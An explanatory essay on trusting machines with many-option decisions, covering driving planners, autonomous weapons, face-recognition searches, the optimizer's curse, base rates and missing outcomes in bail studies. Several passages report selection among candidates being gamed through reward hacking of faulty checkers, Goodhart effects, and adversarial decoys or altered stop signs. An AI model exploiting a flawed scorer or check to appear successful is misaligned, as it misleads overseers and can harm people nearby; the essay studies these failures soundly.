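# Trusting machines to choose among many options: from driving to lethal and investigative decisions

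## What is handed over when a machine makes the choice

Some machines pick one option out of many in situations where a wrong pick can kill someone or ruin a life. A self-driving car that finds a stopped van in its lane either brakes or swerves. An autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, picks one object among the many that its sensors have detected. A police face recognition system compares a security camera picture with millions of stored photographs and returns one face, a procedure called a one-to-many search. The actions or candidates that a machine chooses among at one moment are its option set.

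Some of these cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its cars have serious-injury crashes at less than a tenth of the human rate. Weapons that fit the definition also exist. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence in war, lists among them the US Navy's Phalanx system, Israel's Iron Dome and a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. States disagree about whether to ban such weapons. An official who must approve or refuse such a system first needs to know what the machine does when it chooses.

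### How a machine chooses

The clearest example of the procedure is a self-driving car's motion planner, the program that determines where the car goes over the next few seconds. *FRENETIX* (Trauth, Moller and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source planner developed at the Technical University of Munich. The planner generates candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point along it. It then predicts what other road users will do, scores each candidate, and selects the best one that breaks no rule.

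The planner generates candidate trajectories by laying a grid over the places where the car could be a few seconds from now. The grid covers several distances to the left or right of the intended route, several speeds and several durations. The planner draws a smooth curve from the car's present state to each point. Combining m ways of moving forward with n ways of moving sideways gives m × n trajectories. The planner then discards those that the vehicle could not physically drive. For instance, the tightest curve a car can follow has curvature tan(δ)/L, where δ is the largest steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. A car with three metres between its axles and wheels that turn up to 35 degrees has a minimum turning radius of about 4.3 metres, so the planner discards any candidate with a sharper bend.

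A separate module forecasts the position and speed of each nearby road user and can attach a measure of uncertainty to the forecast. The planner needs these forecasts for the third step, because a trajectory that is safe when nearby cars are parked may cause a deadly collision when they are moving.

The score is a cost, so lower is better. For each trajectory the planner computes

J = ω₁J₁ + ω₂J₂ + … + ωₙJₙ

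where each J with a number measures one undesirable thing and each ω is a weight that fixes how much it matters. The list of undesirable things includes hard acceleration, jerk (a sudden change in acceleration), straying from the target speed or the intended route, closeness to obstacles, and the probability of a collision. The planner sorts the trajectories from cheapest to dearest and tests the cheapest for collisions and for leaving the road. If it fails, the planner tries the next, and it stops at the first that passes both tests. When none passes, it looks for an emergency trajectory with the lowest risk, which it works out from the probability of a collision and the harm one would do. If it cannot compute that either, it brakes to a stop.

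On a powerful desktop computer, generating 180 candidates, discarding the undrivable ones and scoring the rest took about 4 milliseconds, and 800 candidates took about 8. The car follows the highest-scoring candidate for a moment, updates its information about the road and starts again.

People decide a good part of the outcome beforehand, when they set the weights. Trauth and colleagues had the planner overtake a slower vehicle several times, changing only those numbers. With a higher weight on collision probability, the car left more room to the side. When they added a cost for being close to obstacles, it stayed behind the slower vehicle. In an invented example, passing close has a cost of 1 before collision risk is counted and a risk measure of 0.01, while passing wide has a cost of 3 and a risk measure of 0.001. With a weight of 100 on risk, the totals are 2 and 3.1, so the car passes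 close. If an engineer raises the weight to 1,000 while the road and traffic stay the same, the totals become 11 and 4, and the car passes wide.

Many planners share this outline. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) describes a common two-stage design, in which one stage proposes trajectories and the other scores them and selects one. The order of the steps can vary. *SGTP* (2026), on a planner for racing cars, ranks candidates by cost before checking them against the track edge and the other cars. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), which uses the Munich planner to drive simulated vehicles, describes that planner as rejecting unsafe candidates first and then minimising cost. Both orders select the same trajectory, which is the lowest-cost candidate that passes the checks.

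A larger difference is where the score comes from. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner built at the driverless-car company Motional that learns part of its scoring from people. The planner looks eight seconds ahead and can choose one of five levels of jerk for each half second, which gives 5¹⁶ possible sequences, about 150 billion. That is far too many to examine in the tenth of a second allowed, so a search guided by predictions of the surrounding traffic runs 400 times through the more promising branches and returns 100 candidates. A neural network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most human-like of these. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes a similar approach in Aurora's driverless trucks. The system learns most of its ranking from expert drivers, and engineers write fixed rules for rare events such as a vehicle coming the wrong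 way down an interstate. Aurora takes some of those rules directly from the traffic code.

The amount handed over therefore depends on how the machine got its preference. An approver can read and dispute a preference that an engineer has set as weights. When a network has learned the preference from examples, the approver has to go by the car's behaviour and whatever fixed rules surround it.

The same outline fits the weapon and the police face search, though less closely. A weapon's candidates are the objects its sensors detect. Iron Dome, for example, finds them by radar and uses their direction and speed to decide which are viable targets. A weapon's rules might confine it to an area or a period. In a face search, each stored photograph is a candidate, the score measures similarity, and the rule is usually a minimum score below which the system returns nothing. A face search has no prediction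 step. The software estimates whose face this is, and the police have to predict what will happen if they visit that person.

### Terms for testing, counting and law

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. For example, an engineer can write down the limit on curvature, and a program can test every trajectory against it. Usage varies between companies. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) uses the name "validation layer" for a separate onboard system that compares each proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, though that comparison is verification as defined here.

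Validation means checking that the system, as specified, does what people need in the conditions where they will use it. Trauth and colleagues tested their planner, without any special tuning, on 1,750 simulated road scenarios. It solved 1,539 of them and had a collision in 143. The planner checks a trajectory for collisions before accepting it, but the check uses the predicted positions of other cars, so a trajectory can pass and still lead to a crash if a prediction is wrong. Trauth and colleagues attributed around 40 percent of the crashes to wrong predictions and to collisions for which the planner's own car was not responsible.

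Results of this kind hold for a system's "operational design domain", the engineering term for the particular places, weather, speeds and situations for which someone has approved it. Tomov and colleagues confined their planner to following a lane and keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, and tested it on more than 500 miles of driving in the Las Vegas area. Those tests don't justify approving it for an unmarked mountain track.

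Scoring any decision requires a ground truth, a correct answer to compare it with. When Tomov and colleagues train their scoring network, the correct answer is the candidate closest to what an expert driver did in the same scene, because somebody decided that the expert's driving would count as correct.

Two further terms are easily confused. The false positive rate is the share of innocent or harmless cases that a system wrongly flags. If a face search compares a suspect's picture with photographs of 100,000 other people and wrongly flags 100 of them, its false positive rate is 0.1 percent. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among all cases examined. If one person in a database of a million is wanted, the base rate is one in a million, regardless of how accurate the software is.

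The last two terms come from the law of war, which binds anyone who uses a weapon, autonomous or not. Distinction is the rule that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. A soldier who fires at a farmer because he is carrying a long tool has attacked someone the rule protects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A single supply truck is a lawful target, but a commander who expects an attack on it to kill thirty people in the surrounding market may have to let it go.

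### The argument from driving

With these terms in hand, the case for extending the delegation fits in three lines.

1. Machines choose well among many options at speed.
2. Decisions to attack someone and decisions to investigate someone are also choices among many options.
3. So people can trust machines with those decisions.

Driving supports the first line of argument, since a car can consider hundreds of options in a few milliseconds and Waymo publishes its crash figures. *Warfare* offers some support for the second by comparing a weapon, which must find an object and decide whether to engage it, with a car, which must see the road and act on what it sees. It describes the underlying computer vision as very similar, though the training data may differ. For the third, *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who in 2005 listed things robots lack, including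 hunger and fear, and concluded that they would do a better job than human soldiers.

There is also a moral argument against delay. Parkinson (2018), in *Autonomy Is the New Black*, a paper written at the Canadian Forces College, describes a question from the social scientist Iyad Rahwan. Suppose driverless cars could eliminate 99 percent of accidents within ten years, but removing the last one percent would take sixty. If we waited for perfection, some 60 million people would die as a result. Anyone who believes that machines would also kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, or accuse fewer innocent people than detectives do, can make the same argument about weapons or investigations. Parkinson notes, however, that the public debate about cars started with how to program them to act ethically, while the debate about weapons started with whether to program them to act alone at all.

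The conclusion also depends on an assumption that is not in the two premises, that skill at choosing carries over from one kind of option set to another. An approver can test each part of the argument separately. Testing the first premise means calculating how the number of options affects error, validating performance against the driving record, and comparing the result with a human benchmark, the error rate of the people the machine would replace. Testing the second means asking whether an attack or an investigation has a right answer to test against, as a drive without a crash does, and whether anyone can write down the limits on such a choice and verify them. For the conclusion, the approver needs to decide separately about a weapon that selects its own targets and a system that picks out suspects, and to check in both cases whether a person's approval makes the choice any safer.

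### Three meanings of trust

"Trust" in the third line can mean that the machine is reliable, that people are willing to delegate to it, or that someone answers for its errors.

Engineers usually take trust to mean reliability. The philosopher David Danks, interviewed for *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* in the software magazine Increment, ties reliability to predictability, which he measures by what the person deploying the system knows. Somebody who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces does not know in advance how it will move or whom it will treat as hostile. Even a machine that behaves consistently can surprise its user. The Munich planner is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same trajectory, but a passenger who cannot see the inputs cannot foresee the swerve. Danks adds that designers are good at making systems reliable in a particular context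 and less good at making them detect that the context has changed. An enemy can change the context on purpose, much as a few pieces of tape on a stop sign have caused a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign.

People are more willing to let a machine choose when the risk falls on somebody else. Parkinson describes a study by Rahwan and two colleagues in which about 2,000 participants considered a car with failed brakes that must either hit ten pedestrians or kill its own passenger. Seventy-six percent thought it more ethical to sacrifice the passenger, and this was the car they wanted society to adopt, but most would not buy one. This matters for weapons and police searches, because the people who bear the risk of the machine's mistakes are not the ones who decide to use it.

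The remaining sense concerns blame. A crime normally requires a guilty mind, which a machine does not have. *Warfare* describes the resulting worry about an "accountability gap", in which criminal law can punish nobody for a wrongful killing. One reply is that a human still decided to switch the weapon on, and is a better candidate for blame than the tool. That reply weakens as the weapon grows less predictable, because it then seems unfair to blame an operator for an act he neither wanted nor could foresee. Danks still expects Western militaries to hold the person who deployed the weapon responsible, and he thinks this gives them a strong reason not to use such weapons until they really trust them.

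## Work out how the number of options affects error

A machine that compares a thousand options will usually find a better one than a machine that compares ten, but it will predict less accurately how good that option is. If it is searching for one particular person, it will also turn up more of the wrong people. An approver can estimate both kinds of error before testing.

### Why the best score is too high

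Suppose that a planner scores each candidate path, with higher scores being better (the reverse of the costs described earlier), and that every score contains some error. Scores are as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors cancel out across all the candidates. But a path can come top because it is good or because its score is too high, so the top score is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

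*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for students. The machine picks the option with the highest score, so the chosen option scores at least as high as the one that is truly best. Its true value is at most that of the best option. Its score therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's score exceeds that option's true value. This second difference averages zero, so on average the chosen option's score is at least as high as its true value.

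The size of the effect depends on how much the options' true values differ and how noisy the scores are. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the errors. We assume that the true values and the errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, and that the errors are independent of each other and of the true values.

1. Each score is a true value plus an error, so the scores have a spread of √(σ² + τ²).
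2. Let m be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The highest of N scores then averages √(σ² + τ²) × m.
3. True values account for a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the variance in the scores, so an option with score S has an average true value of S × τ²/(σ² + τ²).
4. The chosen option therefore has an average true value of τ²/√(σ² + τ²) × m.

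Subtracting the last figure from the average top score leaves the gap:

gap = σ²/√(σ² + τ²) × m

With σ = τ = 1, so that the noise is as large as the real differences, the rounded averages are:

| Options (N) | Score of the chosen option | Its true value | Gap | True value of the best option available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

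Going from 10 options to 1,000 more than doubles both the true value of the option the machine picks and the gap between that value and the machine's higher estimate. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is the over-optimistic forecast, and that the decision itself may be perfectly good. Better sensors reduce the gap and improve the choice. If σ falls to 0.5, the gap at 1,000 options drops from 2.29 to 0.72 and the chosen option's true value rises to 2.90.

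The gap is widest when the options are equally good, because then only the errors separate them. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, every option is worth zero, and the winning score is too high by 0.85σ with three options and 1.54σ with ten. The gap narrows as the true values move apart. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1 and an error spread of 1, it is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22, but corrected the figure in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after a reader found a mistake in their simulation.

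Errors that the options share also narrow the gap. If a planner misjudges the position of a stopped van, the mistake affects the score of every path near the van, so no single path gains much advantage, though the car may still hit the van.

Real planners do better when they choose among more candidates, but with diminishing returns. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) describes a driving planner that scored 87.6 out of 100 on a simulated benchmark with one candidate, 91.1 with 200, and 91.3 with 300.

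The inflated confidence matters most when a developer reports a system's benefits using the same model that made its choices. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The usual evaluation method, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under other assignments, still showed employment gains of around 60 percent. Training separate models for choosing and evaluating does not reliably prevent this, because both can be biased in the same direction. Of 55 papers they found in *Management Science*, 53 relied on the usual method. An approver should therefore discount a vendor's predicted results and ask for observed outcomes.

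### When more options make the choice worse

The formula assumes that the estimates for all options are equally noisy, that the errors are bell-shaped, and that nobody is trying to fool the machine. When one of these assumptions fails, adding options can lower the true value of the machine's choice as well as make the machine overestimate it.

When a machine scores some options less accurately than others, picking the highest score tends to favour the least accurately scored options. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50. Each additional noisy box makes this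 mistake more likely. A weapon has the same problem when it scores a blurred shape two kilometres away alongside a clear one nearby.

Heavy-tailed errors, in which huge mistakes are rare but not rare enough to ignore, do more damage. Suppose one option in a thousand triggers a sensor fault that gives it such a high score that the machine always chooses it, whatever its true value. At least one such option will appear in 1 percent of sets of 10 options, about 10 percent of sets of 100 and 63 percent of sets of 1,000. If the other options are distributed as in the table above, the average true value of the chosen option rises from 1.08 with 10 options to 1.60 with 100, then falls to 0.84 with 1,000.

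*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that, as scores become more extreme, the options with those scores are in the limit no better than average if the errors have heavy tails and are independent of the true values, and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails. The shape of the error distribution therefore matters as much as the size of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors weaken the link between score and goal only slowly, while errors that follow a power law can reverse it.

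An adversary can cause an extreme error deliberately by building a decoy. In the table, the best of 1,000 genuine objects scores 4.58 on average, so a single decoy that scores 5 will usually beat them all. This risk is not included in σ, which describes accidental errors. A weapon's designers have to expect an enemy to study its scoring rule and build objects to exploit it, a threat that drivers rarely face.

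Experiments have produced the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question while a second model picked the best. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a checker choose among up to 75 candidate movements for a simulated robot arm handling objects near obstacles and human hands. With an accurate checker, going from 1 candidate to 75 cut the share of attempts that broke a safety rule from 10.3 to 4.5 percent. With deliberately faulty checkers, the share fell only to 9.1 percent. In one group of tasks near human hands, the violation rate rose from 10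 to 18 percent as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, though the researchers selected that group because it showed the effect strongly.

They also tried a rule that considered only movements the checker predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe movements that got through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that rise may be because they counted more moments as the number of candidates grew. They left out moments when no candidate looked safe, and those become rarer with more candidates.

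Adding options can also lead a driving system to choose worse paths. In *DriveTTO*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool of candidate paths for six driving planners. The best path in the pool improved, but the path that a single scoring network selected got worse. An approver should therefore ask for results with different numbers of options, including the largest number the machine will face in use.

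### Searching for one person among millions

A car usually has many acceptable paths. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* that 8.4 percent of the paths proposed by one driving planner and 16.6 percent of those proposed by another failed a collision check, so even a path picked at random would usually pass. A database search for a culprit has at most one right answer, and the culprit may not be in the database.

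Suppose that face recognition software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, and that detectives compare a picture with 10 million records. That is a realistic size: IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software on as many as 12 million identities. The detectives should expect 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false matches. If the culprit is in the database half the time, and the software finds him 95 percent of the time when he is, each search yields 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 correct matches on average. The share of returned candidates who are the culprit is

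0.475 / (0.475 + 10) = 4.5 percent

A search covers N records with a false positive rate of f per record. If the culprit is in the database with probability p, and the search finds him with probability d when he is, the share of matches that are correct is pd/(pd + Nf).

A matched person has an over 95 percent chance of being innocent, even though the error rate is one in a million. That rate is the chance of falsely matching one innocent person, and the search has compared the picture with 10 million of them. The base rate is half a culprit per 10 million records, or one in 20 million. The error rate is 20 times higher than that, so most matches are false.

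Returning only the most similar face helps only partly. Even if the culprit always outranked every lookalike, he would rank first in only 47.5 percent of searches. In the rest, the police would almost always receive an innocent person's name.

Raising the threshold, the minimum similarity for a match, reduces false matches but makes the search miss more culprits. The table below shows the share of candidates returned by a search of 10 million records who are the culprit. The detection rates are invented because the real trade-off depends on the software and the picture.

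| False positive rate | Culprits found if in the database | Expected false matches | Share if p = 10% | Share if p = 50% | Share if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 10 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1 | 8% | 31% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80% | 0.1 | 44% | 80% | 88% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 60% | 0.01 | 86% | 97% | 98% |

At the loosest threshold, more than nine in ten candidates are innocent even if the culprit is almost certainly in the database. A smaller database helps if the police have a good reason to think he is in it. If they search 10,000 people whose phones were near the scene, the expected number of false matches at the one-in-a-million rate is 0.01. If there is a 50 percent chance that the culprit is among those people, 98 percent of returned candidates will be the culprit. If the chance is 5 percent, 83 percent will be.

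Approvers also need to check whether a published error rate is per search or per comparison. In NIST (2021), a report on face searches, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return a wrong person, so it depends on the number of people enrolled as well as on the threshold. At a rate of 0.1 percent per search, one search in a thousand returns a wrong person. At 0.1 percent per comparison, each search of 10 million records would produce about 10,000 false matches.

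A large fingerprint search can work when the error rate is low enough. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*, Idemia's software missed 0.03 percent of the people it should have found in a test on 1.6 million images, with false matches in at most 0.1 percent of searches. If each image counts as one comparison, that is about one false match in 1.6 billion comparisons. At that rate, if the culprit were among 10 million records in half of searches, almost 99 percent of matches would be the right person. The test used prints that officials had taken deliberately, and the software would do worse on a smudged print from a crime scene.

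The same arithmetic applies to a weapon that examines everyone in view. Suppose it scans 10,000 people, of whom 10 are combatants, and it detects 95 percent of combatants but wrongly flags 1 percent of civilians. On average, it will flag 9.5 combatants and about 100 civilians, so about 91 percent of the people it selects will be civilians, whom the rule of distinction protects. The same error rates could be tolerable on a battlefield where most people in view are soldiers, but catastrophic in a town.

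### How many situations there are to test

The number of situations a machine can face multiplies, as does the number of its options. Each condition that can be present or absent, such as rain, darkness, a cyclist or a missing lane marking, doubles the number of possible situations. Twenty conditions therefore give 2²⁰ situations, about a million, and 30 give 2³⁰, about a billion. A simulator that runs one situation a second would finish the first set in 12 days and the second in 34 years.

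Treating conditions as yes-or-no also understates the problem, because distances and speeds vary continuously. Rao and colleagues examined one stopping scene in which the high-scoring endpoints lay in a strip 30 centimetres wide. Moving the requested endpoint 5 centimetres sideways changed the path's score from 100 to 0. At 5-centimetre intervals along 10 metres, the car and two other road users would each have 200 positions, so testing every combination would take 200³, or 8 million, tests, even without varying the weather.

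Testers can avoid trying every combination of conditions in two ways. One is to cover the combinations of only a few conditions at a time. For 30 yes-or-no conditions, eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of settings, though they can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. The other is to sample situations in the proportions in which the system will meet them, which gives an estimate of the average failure rate. Sampling suits a car on public roads, where testers can draw the sample from ordinary traffic, but it suits a weapon poorly because an enemy who discovers a rare failure will try to cause it more often.

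### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to correct an inflated score is to shrink it towards the average. Multiplying every score by τ²/(σ² + τ²) turns the winning 4.58 in the first table into 2.29, which is the chosen option's average true value. If all the options have the same noise, their order stays the same, so the machine makes the same choice but forecasts its value more accurately. If the noise differs, the choice can change. Suppose boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a spread of 5. The dice errors have a spread of about 8, so the estimate for the box labelled 60 shrinks to 49, and the machine chooses the accurately labelled box with 50 coins instead.

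This is a simple case of Smith and Winkler's recommendation to combine each estimate with a prior, a description of how good such options usually are. Ben-Haim raises the difficulty of finding a prior. A company with years of driving data can estimate one, but an army entering an unfamiliar town may have nothing to base one on.

Corrections can also make an estimate less stable. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found none that was best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimate did best when the only goal was to pick the winner.

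Yu and colleagues instead lowered the scores of answers unlike those usually given to their checking model. At 512 answers, this penalty raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. On the harder questions, it raised accuracy from 1.7 to 11.0 percent, still well below the peak of 18.5 percent that the method reached with the penalty. Such a penalty can also reject an exceptionally good option for being unusual.

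A stricter threshold causes more missed detections, and the size of the increase varies a good deal. In a NIST fingerprint test described in Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, Tech5's software failed to rank the right record first in 0.04 percent of searches. When the test limited false matches to one search in a thousand, the misses rose to 0.1 percent. The increase could be far larger with blurred camera pictures, as in the invented table, where the strictest threshold misses 40 percent of the culprits in the database.

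Independent evidence can reduce error more than a threshold can. The earlier search had 10 false matches and 0.475 correct ones. If detectives then check phone records that would place 90 percent of culprits at the scene but only one innocent person in a thousand, 0.01 false matches and 0.43 correct ones remain. Each remaining candidate then has about a 98 percent chance of being the culprit.

The evidence has to be independent, though. A second face recognition program that accepted half of the same lookalikes, and 95 percent of the culprits, would raise the share of matches that are correct only from 4.5 to about 8 percent. Rao and colleagues used a version of this remedy in driving, replacing the current path only when two networks both scored the new one higher. Together with a better search for paths, this cut the share of scenes with a score of zero from 1.63 to 1.13 percent. The drawbacks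 are that gathering the evidence takes time and that good options are lost when one of the two sources wrongly rejects them.

Finally, the machine can abstain when no option is good enough. At the strictest threshold in the table, with the culprit in the database half the time, about 69 percent of face searches would return nobody. The police would then have to fall back on ordinary detective work, which takes time and leaves some crimes unsolved. Abstaining also doesn't prevent errors that the machine cannot detect, such as when Khattar and colleagues' checker predicted that unsafe movements were safe.

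The harm from abstaining depends on what happens next. A car that finds no acceptable path can usually brake, although a sudden stop on a motorway is also dangerous. A weapon can hold fire, which spares a misidentified civilian but leaves the forces it protects exposed if the target was an incoming missile.

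## Ask whether the decision has a right answer to test against

Every error rate in the calculations above depends on somebody being able to find out afterwards which choices were wrong. That is usually easy after a drive, but after an arrest, a search or an attack, people may learn only part of the answer, and they never agree on the answers to some questions.

### Three grades of ground truth

Driving comes close to having a right answer to test against. Whether a car has crashed is obvious at once, so a tester can count crashes over every mile it has driven. Crashes are the most important thing to measure, though counting them doesn't settle every question, such as whether the car should have left a cyclist more room when that meant a slower trip.

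Bail and search decisions have only partial ground truth, because the decision itself determines what anyone can observe. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have come to court, so courts see the defendants they wrongly released but not those they wrongly jailed. Searches hide the opposite mistake, because police learn when they have searched an innocent person but not when they have waved on a driver with a gun in the boot.

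Proportionality has no agreed ground truth. Two officers can both estimate that destroying a command post will kill about six civilians and still disagree about whether that is excessive. The result of the attack cannot settle their disagreement, because the rule concerns the harm the attacker expected; an attack that kills nobody by luck may still have been unlawful.

| Decision | What people learn afterwards | What a tester can measure |
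|---|---|---|
| Which path to drive | Whether the car crashed | Crashes per mile |
| Whom to jail before trial | What the released defendants did | Wrong releases, but not wrong detentions |
| Whom to search | What the searched people carried | Fruitless searches, but not missed offenders |
| Whether a person is a combatant | Sometimes, who the dead were | Some wrong attacks, few missed combatants |
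| Whether civilian harm is excessive | How many civilians died | Errors in the forecast of deaths, but not in the judgement |

A machine's decision can also affect the answer used to test it. If a jury convicts a man partly because face recognition software matched him, the conviction is not independent evidence that the match was correct. A strike can destroy the evidence of who was in the building, and the army that carried it out may be the only one counting casualties.

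### Outcomes that the decision hides

Statisticians call the difficulty of having ground truth for only some cases the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome a machine learns from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that human decisions often determine whether anyone observes that outcome.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his time advising a company that made small loans. When loan officers approved an applicant whom the software would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. The company couldn't check this when officers refused someone whom the software would have approved, because there was no loan to repay.

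The gap can make a dangerous rule look safe. Suppose 1,000 defendants have long criminal records, and judges release only the 200 who have a relative in the courtroom promising to bring them back. Twenty of those 200, or 10 percent, miss their court date. Software given data on criminal records but not on relatives will estimate that people with long records miss court 10 percent of the time. If the other 800 would have missed court 40 percent of the time, the true rate for the whole group is (20 + 320)/1,000 = 34 percent.

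More data of the same kind will not correct this error, but inconsistency among the people whose decisions supply the data helps. If some judges release defendants whom others would jail, the record contains outcomes for a wider range of people. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reaches this conclusion with a formal model of hiring software. In the model, an algorithm can remove the biases of earlier human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise, it copies the biases or makes them worse.

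### The New York bail study

The best-known attempt to get around missing outcomes used the differences between judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 555,000 New York City cases from arrests between 2008 and 2013, in which judges had released about 74 percent of the defendants. The researchers trained an algorithm that combined many small decision trees to predict who would fail to appear in court, using the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

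The algorithm's predictions differed sharply from the judges' decisions. Judges had released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. No outcomes are missing from this failure rate, because it covers only defendants the judges released.

Kleinberg and colleagues could compare the algorithm with judges as a whole because the courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of those released miss court. A stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 104 of those released miss court. The researchers let the algorithm choose 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail, and they don't have to guess any outcomes because all 900 were released. If 50 of those 100 had missed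 court, that leaves 85 who missed court among the 800 still free. The algorithm has then released as many people as the stricter judge did, and 19 fewer of them missed court.

The method can test the algorithm when it jails someone whom a judge released, but not when it releases someone whom even the lenient judge jailed. For a full comparison, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with those of released defendants who were similar in the available data. In that simulation, the algorithm reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear. The study calls these failures "crime", but it mainly measures missed court dates because New York law told judges to consider only flight risk.

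The most obvious objection is that judges know things the records omit. A defendant's manner in court or the presence of his family might explain why a judge released one person and jailed another with the same record. If so, the jailed defendants were riskier than the released defendants with the same records, and the simulation overstates the gain. Kleinberg and colleagues replied that the comparison between lenient and strict judges also favoured the algorithm. They also built a model that used the records alone to predict what the judges would do, and it made better decisions than the judges did. This suggests that whatever else the judges noticed misled them more often than it helped.

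Another objection is that judges may value things other than attendance at court. A judge who releases a single mother despite a high risk of flight may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that her children mattered more. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined while also reducing racial disparities, but they could not list everything a judge might value. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later tested whether judges' decisions could be consistent with accurate predictions. He estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News. His estimate supports the claim that many judges err, but that claim is more modest than a 24.7 percent improvement.

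The algorithm's own errors may also affect some defendants more than others. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied bail algorithms in New York City and found that correcting for the missing outcomes made the predictions more accurate, and that related corrections removed discrimination between defendants who would have behaved the same way. An approver should therefore ask a vendor how it dealt with missing outcomes, since an algorithm trained only on released defendants may be less accurate and less fair than it could be.

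### What a randomised trial can recover

A simulation of past cases is weaker evidence than a trial. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial covering 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Chance determined whether the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. The score uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula converts the score into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature.

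The trial can show whether the advice reduced mistakes, even though nobody observes how many people needlessly faced cash bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the advice, judges release 700, of whom 100 reoffend and 600 do not. With it, they release 740, of whom 105 reoffend and 635 do not. The advice has led to 5 more wrong releases. But defendants were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups contain about the same number of people who would not reoffend if released. Since 35 more of these people are free in the second group, about 35 fewer face cash bail. The advice has prevented a net total of about 30 mistakes.

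In the trial, the advice did not significantly change the judges' error rate. Judges' decisions differed from the score's recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases when they had not seen it and in 24.5 percent when they had. The score alone did worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

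The comparison with the score alone is less exact, because no case was decided by the score alone. In the group without advice, judges demanded cash bail against the score's recommendation in 89 of 943 cases, or 9.4 percent. In each of those cases, either the judge or the score was wrong, but not both. Based on that group alone, the difference between their error rates could therefore fall anywhere in a range 2 × 9.4 = 18.8 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining both groups, and D'Amour notes that no method can narrow it further without extra assumptions.

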